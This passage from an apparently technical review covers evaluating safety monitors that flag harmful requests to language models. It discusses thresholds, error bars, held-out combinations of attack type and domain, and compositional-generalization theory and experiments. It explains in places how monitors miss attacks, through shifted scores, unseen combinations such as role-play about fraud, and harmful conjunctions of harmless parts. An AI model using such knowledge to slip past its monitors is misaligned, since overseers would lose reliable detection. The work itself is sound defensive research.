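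The training sets contain the same number of cases but are not equally varied. The four-cell training set covers only two attack types and two domains, so some of that monitor's drop in performance may come from this narrowness rather than from the absence of role-play or fraud in particular. Withholding a different attack type, such as encoding, and testing on the same cell would give a rough idea of how much the narrowness contributes.

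### Thresholds set on familiar cells

The tester should set each monitor's threshold on harmless cases from cells that both monitors trained on, because an operator has to choose the threshold before knowing which combinations will turn up. Recall can then be very low even when the monitor still ranks the cases well.

Suppose scores in the familiar cells are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for harmless cases and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless cases. Now suppose the new pairing shifts every score in the withheld cell by the same amount.

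| Scores in the withheld cell | AUC within the cell | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | .98 | .75 | 1% |
| 1.5 lower | .98 | .20 | under 0.01% |
| 1.5 higher | .98 | .99 | 20% |

AUC stays the same whether the scores fall or rise, because it depends only on their order. If the scores fall, the monitor misses four attacks in five. If they rise, recall improves but the monitor blocks a fifth of legitimate requests, and a tester who scored only the attacks would report a success.

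MTK is a sharp example of this effect. With Llama-2, its AUC on SAA attacks was .94, but it caught 11% of the attacks at a threshold meant to flag 5% of real users' harmless prompts. The SAA scores were clustered just below that threshold, so lowering it enough to raise the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% raised recall from 11% to 100%. Tehabsim and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of ranking. For example, another detector, HiddenDetect, had an AUC of .09 on SAA with Llama-3. Lowering its threshold would flag the harmless prompts before the attacks. A tester can separate the two problems by scoring the withheld cell again with a threshold fitted to its own harmless cases. This second score is useful for diagnosis but overstates the performance an operator would get.

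The threshold can also fail on harmless requests. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for 5% false positives on a curated collection of instructions, MTK flagged between 12% and 27% of real users' prompts, depending on the monitored model. With one threshold fixed across domains, the false positive rate of the probe in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* reached 77% to 94%. When Fomin withheld whole datasets, the threshold with the best F1 score was 0.01, far from the usual default of 0.5.

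Strict thresholds also need more harmless cases than testers often have. Suppose the tester sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. The chance that the true false positive rate is still above 5% is .95<sup>m</sup>, which falls below 5% only when m reaches 59. To keep the rate below 1% with the same confidence, the tester needs 299 cases. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applied this rule to monitors for AI agents. One test had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold, too few for the rule to set one. In another, thresholds meant to allow a false positive rate of 10% produced rates of 19% to 20%. More data would not necessarily have fixed that, because the calculation assumes that the harmless cases a monitor sees in use resemble those used to set the threshold, which may not be true of a new combination.

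### Error bars, seeds and cells

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion p measured on n independent cases:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(.60 × .40/100) = .049

A recall of .60 on 100 attacks is therefore compatible with a true recall from about .50 to .70. The difference between the two monitors can be estimated more precisely than if they had been tested on separate samples, because both are tested on the same attacks. If the 60 attacks that one monitor catches are all among the 90 that the other catches, the standard error of the .30 difference is .046, compared with .057 for separate samples.

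The formula works poorly in small cells. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time in tests with 100 cases. If a monitor catches ten attacks out of ten, the formula gives a standard error of zero. Bowyer et al. recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval instead. For ten catches out of ten, the Wilson interval is .72 to 1.00.

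Shared seed requests matter more. If the 100 attacks come from ten seeds, each in ten wordings, and the monitor either catches or misses all ten wordings of a request, the standard error is .155. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which uses the data to estimate how strongly results for related cases correlate. On one reading comprehension benchmark, it was three times the standard error calculated as if the cases were independent. According to Bowyer and colleagues, even this correction fails when there are few clusters, which here are the seeds. A tester with money for 100 more attacks should therefore spend it on new seeds instead of new wordings.

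Repeated attempts cause the same problem with false alarms. Gao calculates that a monitor with a 5% false positive rate per attempt will raise at least one false alarm in 40% of harmless tasks if an agent attempts each task ten times and the errors are independent.

Running more seeds on one withheld pairing, such as role-play with fraud, gives a more precise estimate of the gap for that pairing but no information about others, such as encoding with chemistry. A claim about new pairings in general should therefore count each withheld pairing as one observation. A Latin square with four attack types and four domains yields 16 gaps, and if their standard deviation is .12, the standard error of the average is .12/√16 = .03. This is probably too small, because gaps that share an attack type or a domain tend to be correlated. A mixed-effects model can account for this by giving each attack type,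 domain and seed its own random offset. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes such models as a generalization of Miller's clustered formula.

Results also vary between training runs of the same method. On a medical dataset in *WILDS*, accuracy on new hospitals averaged 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs. The tester should train each monitor several times but should not count the extra runs as extra cells. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, trained image classifiers five times for each of 14 new domains and counted 14 results rather than 70.

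### Choosing the model without the withheld cells

Developers usually try many settings before they settle on a monitor. If they choose by the score on the withheld cells, luck inflates the winner's score. Suppose 20 versions all have a true recall of .60, and the developer tests each on 100 attacks. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be about .69 on average.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much the method of choosing settings matters for image classifiers tested on new domains. One training method, invariant risk minimization, scored 51.8% on a set of coloured digits when they chose its settings using a random sample from the training domains, and 70.2% when they used the test domain, even with only 20 evaluations on it. They do not consider the second figure valid for a benchmark. Published monitors may also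 benefit from lucky choices. When Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK with about 50 random seeds, the seed in its released settings had the best average AUC for three of the four monitored models and the second best for the other, a result they do not try to explain.

It is less clear what to select on instead. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got better results from a random sample of the training domains than from leaving out one training domain at a time, though most of that advantage came from the coloured digits. In *WILDS*, a validation set of new domains did as well or better, perhaps because its datasets have more domains to learn from. Zaveri combined the two approaches in one rule and fixed it before testing on two further datasets. Compared with using a random sample, the rule changed accuracy by +0.1 points (95% interval −0.7 to +1.0). A monitor's developer could reasonably validate on familiar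 cells or on a few extra held-out pairings, provided those pairings stay out of the final test. Kramár and colleagues likewise used separate validation and test distributions for their Gemini probes.

The choice of metric may matter more. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared rules for deciding when to stop training by the model's accuracy on its worst group of cases. Across six datasets, stopping at the highest overall accuracy left worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below what the best possible choice would have given, and stopping at the highest AUC left it 8.4 points below. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy left it only 1.8 points below. For a monitor, worst-class accuracy is the lower of its recall and the share of harmless cases it lets through, and computing it requires no labels for attack type or domain. The groups in those datasets were sometimes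 rare in training but never absent, so the advantage may be smaller for withheld combinations.

Both monitors in a matched comparison need the same rule, whatever it is, and the same number of attempts. Otherwise part of the combination gap will come from one monitor being better tuned.

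## What theory says about predicting unseen combinations

A matched comparison measures how much performance a monitor lost because a cell was missing from training, but not whether the remaining cells held enough information to predict the missing one. Theorists can answer that question by assuming something about how the factors combine. If each factor contributes separately, a small number of cells determines all the others. If two factors interact, cells that contain only one of them may provide no information about the pair.

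### Energies that add up

Mahajan and colleagues call the move from training to a test of new combinations a compositional shift. Their two conditions for such a shift, described earlier, don't by themselves make a new cell predictable, because role-play attacks about fraud could in principle look like nothing else in the grid. The researchers therefore add an assumption about p(x | z), the probability of case x in cell z:

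p(x | z) = exp(−E<sub>1</sub>(x, z<sub>1</sub>) − … − E<sub>m</sub>(x, z<sub>m</sub>)) / Z(z)

Each of the m factors has an energy E, a number that is low when the case fits the factor's level and high when it doesn't. Z(z) is a constant that makes the probabilities in a cell add up to one. The energy for role-play depends on the text but not on whether the cell's domain is fraud or chemistry.

Adding energies multiplies probabilities, so a case is likely only if it fits every level of its cell. In one of the paper's examples, online comments have one energy for toxic language and another for the demographic group mentioned. Each energy can be any function of the text. The assumption only rules out a term that depends on two factors jointly. Earlier theories often required the input itself to be a sum of parts, which fails even for the colour and shape of an object in a photograph.

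### From three cells to the fourth

In the bird photographs, the missing cell is waterbirds on land. To predict it from the three training cells, we can write each cell as a row of zeros and ones that marks its levels.

| Cell | Waterbird | Landbird | Water | Land | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Landbird on water | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
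| **Sum: waterbird on land** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |

The same weights work for energies. Suppose a photograph of a duck on grass has energy 1 for waterbird, 4 for landbird, 5 for water and 2 for land. Its total energies in the three training cells are 6, 9 and 6. The weighted sum is 6 − 9 + 6 = 3, which equals the energy for waterbird plus the energy for land.

Mahajan and colleagues call the set of cells within reach of this method the discrete affine hull. It contains every cell whose row is a weighted sum of the rows of training cells, with weights that add up to one and may be negative. They prove that a model with additive energies that matches the true distribution in every training cell also matches it in every cell of the hull. The proof has four steps:

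1. In each training cell, the learned total energy equals the true total energy plus a constant that is the same for every case.
2. The row of a missing cell in the hull is a weighted sum of training rows. Because energies add, its true and learned energies are the same weighted sums of the energies in the training cells.
3. The learned energy in the missing cell therefore equals the true energy plus a weighted sum of constants, which is again the same for every case.
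4. Probabilities in a cell must add up to one, so Z(z) cancels the constant and the two distributions match.

### Which cells are within reach

With two factors, a tester can find the hull by drawing a graph. Each level is a dot, and a line joins two dots if their combination appears in training. A missing combination is in the hull if a path connects its two levels. In the birds example, a path runs from waterbird to water to landbird to land, and the weights on its three lines are positive, negative and positive. The weights on longer paths alternate in the same way.

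The paper's appendix instead draws cells as dots, with a line between any two cells that share a level. Both drawings divide the training data into the same separate networks. The appendix proves that the hull consists of exactly those pairings whose levels belong to the same network.

The invented shortcut example from earlier fits this result. Its attacks filled five cells of a three-by-three grid: role-play with chemistry, and encoding and decomposition each with hacking and fraud. Role-play and chemistry form a separate network, so role-play with fraud is outside the hull. Suppose each level adds a number to a harm score. A developer could add 5 to the number for role-play and subtract 5 from the number for chemistry without changing any score in training, but the predicted score for role-play with fraud would rise by 5. Mahajan and colleagues apply the same argument to energies to show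 that the training data cannot determine what happens outside the hull. Their written proof covers two factors, but the argument works for more. Adding role-play attacks about hacking would join the two networks and bring every missing cell inside the hull.

Each fold of the four-by-four Latin square leaves twelve pairings of attack type and domain in training, and these link all the attack types and domains into one network. Withholding a diagonal of a two-by-two grid leaves two pairings that have no attack type or domain in common, which is why that split fails.

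The drawing can mislead when there are more than two factors. Suppose role-play appears only with chemistry and encoding only with fraud, but both pairs appear in chat messages and on web pages. The formats connect all the dots, but the training cells don't determine separate weights for attack type and domain. A tester can instead put the rows of zeros and ones into a matrix and compute its rank, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. If the training cells have the same rank as the full grid, every cell can be predicted from them.

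### How many cells are enough

The smallest sufficient number of cells equals the number of unknowns. One unknown is the value of a baseline cell, and each factor with n levels adds n − 1 differences from that baseline. The 144-cell grid, whose factors have 4, 3, 4 and 3 levels, therefore needs at least 1 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 11 cells. For m factors with d levels each, the appendix gives the same count as m(d − 1) + 1, which is 2d − 1 for two factors.

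One choice that works is a baseline cell, such as role-play about chemistry on Model A in a chat message, plus the ten cells that differ from it in only one of those four things. To predict the result for persuasion about drugs on Model C in a code file, the tester adds the results of the four cells that each make one of these changes to the baseline, then subtracts three times the baseline result.

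Eleven cells would be a poor target in practice, because errors build up. If each cell's result has an independent standard error of .10, that prediction has a standard error of √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 9) × .10 = .36. The arrangement of the cells also matters. The shortcut example has five cells, the minimum for a three-by-three grid, but four of them form a closed loop, so any three of those determine the fourth.

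Choosing cells at random requires more of them. Mahajan and colleagues show that, for m factors with d levels each, about 2cd(m + 1 + ln d) random draws are enough to predict every cell in the grid with a probability of at least 1 − 1/c. For ten factors with ten levels each, about 2,660 draws give at least a 90% chance of being able to predict all ten billion cells. The bound is useless for small grids because it can exceed the number of cells. With four factors of four levels, it requires 511 draws for the same 90% chance, but the grid has only 256 cells.

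In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) reach a similar number from an assumption about the model instead of the data. They assume that a network's features, the numbers it computes from an image, are linearly factored, meaning the feature vector for a red square is a vector for red plus a vector for square. If the vectors are also sufficiently independent, two combinations per level are enough to train a linear classifier that recognises both levels in every unseen pair.

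For four attack types and four domains, their arrangement would look like this:

| | Chemistry | Hacking | Fraud | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Role-play** | Train | Train | | |
| **Encoding** | | Train | Train | |
| **Decomposition** | | | Train | Train |
| **Persuasion** | Train | | | Train |

These eight cells form a single ring and are one more than the minimum of seven for an additive model. Adding the four equations for the diagonal cells and subtracting the other four gives zero, so the proof is wrong to treat the eight equations as independent. The result still holds because the proof also centres each factor's vectors to sum to zero, which supplies the missing information.

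The advice to use two combinations per level is safe only if those combinations connect all the levels, as the ring does. A tester could instead pair role-play and encoding with chemistry and hacking, and decomposition and persuasion with fraud and drugs. Each level would still appear in two combinations, but the two groups would have no levels in common, so the training data would not determine how the classifier responds to role-play about fraud.

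Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, proved a result in the opposite direction. They studied linear classifiers that read fixed features, as simple activation probes do. They required the classifiers to recognise every combination correctly and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of cells they were trained on. With two levels per factor and standard training, classifiers can meet both requirements only if the features are linearly factored and the directions for different factors are at right angles. Requiring identical probabilities is strict, and the paper presents it as an idealization. Pretrained vision models only partly meet the condition on features. Sums of level vectors explained roughly 40% to 60% of the variation in their features, compared with 12% to 42% for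 a random baseline.

### How an ordinary monitor differs

An ordinary classifier does not automatically use the information in the hull. Mahajan and colleagues illustrate this with four clouds of points centred at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). The classifier must recover the signs of the two coordinates of a point's cloud centre, but training omits the last cloud. At the centre of the missing cloud, even an ideal classifier for the training data gives only a 47% chance that the first sign is negative, because it treats the point as a stray from one of the other three clouds. The correct probability is 88% when all four clouds are equally common.

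Their method, compositional risk minimization, corrects for this in two stages. It first trains a classifier to predict the whole combination, such as bird and background, using one energy per level and an adjustable constant for each training cell. It then calculates the constants for the missing cells from the training data and treats all combinations as equally likely. On the bird photographs with one group missing, accuracy on the worst group averaged 78.7%, compared with 55.7% without the recalculated constants and 43.0% for ordinary training.

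A monitor's developer would need attack type and domain labels for every training case, but most monitors are trained only on harm labels. Mahajan and colleagues call the need for these extra labels a key limitation. Assuming that all combinations are equally likely would also be inaccurate for a service where attacks are rare, so the developer would have to supply better estimates of how common each combination is or reset the threshold.

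The guarantee also fails if attackers start writing role-play prompts in a new style, because the same factor levels then produce a different distribution of cases.

A less obvious problem is that the theorem requires exact probabilities for every possible case in every training cell. Under additive energies, the probability of a text among role-play attacks about fraud is proportional to

p(x | role-play, hacking) × p(x | encoding, fraud) / p(x | encoding, hacking)

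Let x be a fictional con man's letter in plain English. Such a letter would almost never appear among encoded requests of either kind, so the training data gives no useful estimate of the last two probabilities. The formula still depends on their ratio. A real monitor's estimate of that ratio has to come from its architecture and earlier training, which the theorem does not cover.

### Harm that appears only in combination

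Additivity fails outright when two ingredients are harmless separately but harmful together. The numbers in this invented example are harm scores on a log-odds scale, where −2 means a 12% chance of harm.

| | A museum | A named private person |
|---|---|---|
| **Asks what they do** | What does the museum exhibit? (−2) | What is her job? (−2) |
| **Asks for a daily timetable** | When does the museum open and close? (−2) | When does she leave home, and by which route? (missing) |

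The additive prediction for the missing cell is −2 − (−2) + (−2) = −2, so the monitor lets the request through. If the correct score is +3, the interaction is 5, which can't be inferred from the other three cells. More museum questions would make the prediction more precise but wouldn't correct it.

Compositional risk minimization would not solve this by itself. It might correctly recognise both the request for a timetable and the named private person, but someone would still have to specify that the combination is dangerous. A monitor built on a pretrained language model may already have learned about stalking, in which case it catches the request because of its pretraining, not because of the labelled cells.

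Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, show that some models behave additively on new pairs even though nothing in their design forces them to. They study kernel models, which make predictions from the similarity between a new case and the training cases. These models approximate very wide neural networks and, under certain conditions, fine-tuning. The theory assumes that the similarity of two cases depends only on how many levels they share. The model's output is then

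- f<sub>1</sub>(attack) + f<sub>2</sub>(domain) + f<sub>12</sub>(attack, domain) for a pair that appears in training
- f<sub>1</sub>(attack) + f<sub>2</sub>(domain) for a new pair

The joint term lets the model fit any training data, including a harmful conjunction it has seen. That term is absent for a conjunction it has not seen, so the model predicts from the sum alone.

With three or more factors, a kernel model's output also includes a term for every smaller combination that appears in training. If role-play about chemistry is harmful on every monitored model, the kernel model can learn this from Models B and C and apply it to Model A. This helps explain why withholding a pair is a harder test than withholding a three-way combination whose pairs all remain in training.

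Allowing for interactions raises the minimum number of cells. Counting the unknowns for the 144-cell grid as before gives:

| Effects that may matter | Minimum number of cells |
|---|---|
| Single levels only | 11 |
| Single levels and pairs | 48 |
| Everything up to three-way combinations | 108 |
| Everything up to four-way combinations | 144 |

The 48 cells must include every pair of levels at least once. If a pair interacts and never appears in training, data from the other cells cannot make up for its absence.

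*Learning by Analogy*, a 2025 paper on generating images from descriptions, reaches a similar rule for hidden steps. It treats an image as the product of a hierarchy of modules, and a model can generate a new combination if the inputs to each module have already occurred together in some training example. For example, a model can produce a peacock eating rice if it has learned the necessary module from a chicken eating rice. By the same reasoning, a monitor trained on requests to track a named politician might catch a request to track a neighbour if it represents both as people. The rule is easier to satisfy when each module has few inputs.

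Another approach is to assume a particular shape for the interaction. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) models a numerical outcome as separate effects plus functions of weighted sums of the inputs, and places the random noise inside the model instead of adding it at the end. The method can then predict combinations after training on data where only one input varies at a time. This goes beyond additivity, but the accuracy of the predictions depends on the assumed shape being right. It is hard to see how a tester would justify a shape for factors such as role-play and fraud, which are categories, not quantities.

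### When additive tasks still go wrong

Even when the correct rule is additive, a model may not learn it. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained kernel models to add two numbers between −4 and 4, using only pairs that included a zero. The models fitted the training pairs perfectly but gave answers that were too small on new pairs. They had stored part of each training answer in the joint term, which is absent for a new pair. The paper calls this a memorization leak and shows that it multiplies every new answer by

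m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

p is the number of values that appear with every other value in training, and S is the share of the representation devoted to each single number. If S is .4 for each number, the remaining .2 goes to the pair. The answers then shrink to .67 of their correct size when p = 1 and to .86 when p = 3. Convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers trained on pairs of images showed the same shrinkage.

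The result concerns sums of numbers, but similar shrinkage in a monitor's scores could make it miss attacks. If the average score for attacks in the withheld cell fell from 3 to 2, most of them would fall below a threshold of 2.33, even if they still ranked above the harmless cases.

A split can also create a shortcut. In another of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, each input has a context and two features. The first feature gives the correct category in context 1, and the second gives it in context 2. The hardest test withholds every input where the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. Always answering "category 1" in context 1 and "category 2" in context 2 is then right for two-thirds of the remaining inputs but wrong for every withheld one.

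Kernel models scored either 100% or 0% on this test, depending on how strongly their representation encoded pairs relative to single components. The deep networks did worse than chance. When the researchers withheld fewer combinations, the shortcut worked on only 9/16 of the training data, far more kernel models generalized, and the deep networks beat chance. A tester who withholds cells from a monitor's grid should therefore check how well each factor alone predicts harm in the cells that remain.

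## Controlled experiments with language and vision models

Researchers have measured how well networks handle combinations missing from training, mostly on artificial tasks where a program generates every case and records its parts. None of these tasks is safety monitoring. Many require a full written answer, which is harder than choosing between "harmful" and "harmless", so the size of the performance drop on unseen combinations matters less here than what makes it larger or smaller.

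### SCAN and CFQ

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN in 2018, a dataset of written commands that a model must translate into actions, so "jump twice and turn left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN. In one split, the training set includes commands such as "walk" and "walk twice" but contains "jump" only by itself, and the test set includes "jump twice".

Keysers and colleagues built CFQ to apply the same idea to more realistic language. The model reads a question about films, people or companies and writes a database query that would answer it. CFQ's grammar has 443 rules, compared with 38 in SCAN's. They trained three kinds of network from scratch, on about 96,000 questions for CFQ and 8,000 commands for SCAN. They compared random splits with maximum-divergence splits, the most divergent their greedy algorithm could build.

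| Accuracy (%) | CFQ, random | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, random | SCAN, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time, while a transformer, the design behind today's language models, compares all the words with one another. Accuracy differed far less between these designs than between splits. A shortage of data doesn't explain the collapse either, since accuracy on random CFQ splits stayed above 95% with a tenth of the training questions.

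Across the CFQ splits, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length between training and test cases accounted for only 11% to 22%. On SCAN, accuracy stayed close to 100% until divergence reached about 0.2, but on the more complex CFQ it dropped at a lower divergence.

Splits with similar divergence can still produce very different scores. The three maximum-divergence splits of CFQ have almost the same divergence (0.69 to 0.71), but the networks scored 29% to 37% on one of them and averaged below 14% on the other two. A tester who builds only one such split could get a misleading result. The most common error was to leave out part of the question. For "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", the best network wrote a query that left out "female".

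### Where language models stand on these tests

Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text before training on the task, has closed much of the gap on CFQ. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020) reports 40.2% on the maximum-divergence splits for a version of Google's T5 model with 3 billion parameters and 40.9% for one with 11 billion. The best variant reached 42.1%. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) reports averages of 79% to 84% with two open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). Both are small models from 2024, and the largest current models would probably do better.

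Longer outputs remain difficult. The same two models scored only 12% to 23% on a SCAN split with short action sequences for training and longer ones for testing.

The lower figures in both ranges come from ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the correct answer piece by piece. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the finished answer, added two to three points on CFQ and three to twelve on long SCAN commands. Fu and Liu found that models trained with ordinary fine-tuning gave wrong answers containing more fragments common in the training data, much like the shortcuts a monitor can learn. When they gave Llama ten attempts at each test question, the two training methods performed nearly equally. Reinforcement learning mainly made the model more likely to pick the right answer from those it could already produce.

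Specialised systems can solve SCAN almost completely. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.6% for a system that is given a specification of the grammar. Nobody could write such a specification for jailbreaks. According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), methods with near-perfect scores need either extra generated training data or drastic changes to the architecture that nobody has shown to work at scale beyond these tests. A simpler remedy is to vary the training data. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) got near-perfect results from standard networks on new uses of a word with changes such as adding more verbs.

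A good result on one of these tests is a weak predictor of results on the others. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, ranked six kinds of model on 18 splits of four datasets. Rankings from different splits had an average correlation of only .22, compared with .76 for the same split run with different random seeds. On SCAN's "jump" split, T5 scored 95.0% and BART, another pretrained model, scored 0.4%, though the two were within five points of each other on a different test of new combinations. Rankings agreed better (.54) between datasets of human-written questions. Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, had already found that SCAN scores correlate poorly with results on such questions. A developer choosing between two monitors should therefore build the grid from cases close to the service's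 own traffic, because a different grid could easily reverse the ranking.

### New combinations that are not missing pairs

The grids described so far record which ingredients a case contains, but not how many it combines or in what order. Program synthesis, where a model infers a hidden program from examples of its inputs and outputs, offers a wider range of holdouts. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) uses five splits from earlier work on DeepCoder, a collection of short programs that transform lists of numbers. A typical program sorts a list, adds 1 to every number, drops the small ones and sums the rest. The right-hand column of the table gives invented equivalents of these splits for a monitor.

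| Split | Programs in training | Programs in the test | Equivalent for a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer programs | One to four steps | Five steps | Attacks that stack more tricks than any in training |
| Mixed groups | Operations from one of two groups | Operations from both groups | Wording tricks and encoding tricks, never mixed in training |
| Reversed order | One group always before the other | The opposite order | A role-play story wholly in code, after training on stories with only the request in code |
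| New operation | One operation used only alone, or not at all | That operation with others | Base64 requests with no other trick in training, then Base64 inside a story |
| New function | One operation with subtraction and minimum | The same operation with addition, multiplication and maximum | Translation into French in training, then into Swahili |

Reversed order is easy to miss on a monitor's grid. If the tester replaces attack type with yes-or-no factors for role-play and encoding, both orders fall into the same cell, so the reversed order won't appear as a new combination in the coverage figures. The tester would have to add order as a factor to distinguish them.

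Macfarlane and colleagues designed a network that learns a small vocabulary of operations and applies them one after another. They compared it with an earlier network that stores each program as a single vector. The new network did better on longer programs and mixed groups, while the earlier one did better on reversed order and new functions, so a network that handles one kind of recombination well may not handle another.

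They also ran three simpler tests. The first trained networks to move list items one to five places to the left and tested them on moves of six to ten places. The second trained them on moves of seven to nine places and tested them on moves of one to three. The third trained them on single operations and tested them on sequences of those operations. Every network scored at least .95 on familiar tasks. On the new ones, the rival methods scored between 0 and .03 for moves and between .13 and .29 for sequences. The new network did no better until the researchers added a search at test time, which raised its scores to .99, 1.00 and .91. The network had learned one operation that moved a list one place and another that moved it two, and the search used the first four times and the second twice to move a list eight places.

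This method is hard to apply to monitors. The search adjusts the program until it reproduces several worked examples of the new task, so a monitor would similarly need a few labelled cases from the withheld cell.

### How many combinations a vision model needs

The most systematic evidence on how many cells to fill comes from experiments with images. Uselis and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, to name two properties, such as the colour and identity of a digit. Each property had n possible values, and each value appeared in training with k values of the other property. With n = 3 and k = 2, there are six training cells and three withheld ones.

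Accuracy was close to 100% on new images from the six familiar cells. On the withheld cells it fell by 27% to 95%, according to the paper's summary, with a drop of about 78% for digit recognition. In each dataset, accuracy on at least one property fell by only 3% to 17%. The six cells form a connected ring, so they would have been enough to predict the other three under the additive assumptions described earlier, but the networks had not learned features that satisfied those assumptions.

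Drops of 60% to 80% remained after a fourfold increase in training images of the same combinations. This result is limited because the experiment used k = 1. Each colour then appears with only one digit, so the two labels always change together, as in the two-by-two grid with a withheld diagonal, and no number of extra images could separate them. The experiment shows that more images of the same combinations can't replace the missing ones, but it doesn't test whether more data would help when the training cells do separate the two properties.

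Adding combinations helped a great deal, even with the size of the training set held constant.

| Share of combinations in training | What the network's features contained | Accuracy on withheld combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10% | Neither property reliably | Around chance |
| About 25% to 75% | Both properties, but not as separate sums | 60% to 80% |
| Above about 75% | Both properties, nearly as separate sums | Above 90% on most datasets |

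In the middle row, a classifier trained on every combination could identify both properties perfectly from the features, so the features contained the necessary information. A classifier trained on only some combinations was still unreliable on the rest. An activation probe could fail for the same reason, even if the monitored model represents both role-play and fraud.

Uselis and colleagues trained small classifiers on the frozen features of several pretrained vision models, including CLIP, which learned from captioned images, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. All the pretrained models beat the network trained from scratch, and all still improved as the training set covered more combinations. When the researchers estimated a vector for each value from only two combinations, the best model exceeded 90% on at least one property in every dataset. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2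 on shape. The researchers chose the best version of each network trained from scratch by its score on the test set. This favours the model, so a fairer procedure would have shown larger drops.

### Training methods compared when one group is missing

If a developer can't fill the missing cells, a different training method may recover some of the loss. "Compositional Risk Minimization" tests the two-stage method described earlier on five standard datasets, removing one group at a time, and on a sixth, NICO++, which has 360 groups and already lacked some of them. It compares the method with several others, including two that also use group labels. Group DRO gives most weight to whichever group the model is handling worst, and logit correction adjusts the model's scores for how common each group is. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, averaged over the choice of missing group.

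| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Logit correction | Compositional risk minimization | The same method, no group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird, background) | 43.0 | 42.3 | 75.5 | 78.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA (hair colour, gender) | 39.0 | 67.8 | 57.4 | 81.8 | 89.0 |
| MetaShift (animal, setting) | 60.5 | 63.8 | 68.2 | 73.4 | 74.7 |
| MultiNLI (relation between sentences, negation) | 7.5 | 34.3 | 54.3 | 58.7 | 74.7 |
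| CivilComments (toxicity, people mentioned) | 55.9 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 67.9 | 70.0 |
| NICO++ (object, context) | 35.3 | 36.7 | 35.3 | 40.3 | 39.0 |

Group DRO shows why testing with every group present can mislead. With no group missing, it scored 87.3% on Waterbirds and 91.0% on CelebA, slightly better than compositional risk minimization, but it can't give extra weight to a group with no examples. Average accuracy can also mislead, since ordinary training on MultiNLI averaged 68.4% but reached only 7.5% in the worst group.

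The advantage of compositional risk minimization varied widely across datasets. On CivilComments, the dataset closest to a monitor's task, it beat logit correction by only about two points, and its lead on NICO++ was smaller than the standard error of its score. On CelebA it led the next best method by 14 points, and by 28.9 when the researchers added three more attributes, which suggests that the method helps more as the grid grows. It still failed badly in some cases, with a worst-group accuracy of 31.0% when one particular group was missing from MultiNLI.

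These experiments differ from the combination holdout recommended for monitors because the correct label is one of the two factors. Removing waterbirds on land leaves a training set in which every bird on land is a landbird. The same bias arises when a tester withholds only the harmful cases in a cell. The researchers also didn't replace the images and texts they removed. Some of the drop therefore comes from a biased and smaller training set, so the figures are better for comparing methods than for estimating a combination gap.

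### Pretraining may already have supplied the missing combination

One objection to such tests on pretrained models is that a developer controls only the last stage of training. A language model's pretraining data may include thousands of role-play stories about fraud, in which case withholding the combination of role-play and fraud from the monitor's training data wouldn't make it new to the model.

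Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, tested this objection with a modified benchmark. In the original, *COGS* (2020), a model translates sentences into logical formulas, and the test includes words in grammatical roles they never had in training. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training ("The hedgehog saw the cat") but as an object in the test ("The cat saw the hedgehog"). T5 scored about 83%, but its pretraining text almost certainly contained "hedgehog" as an object.

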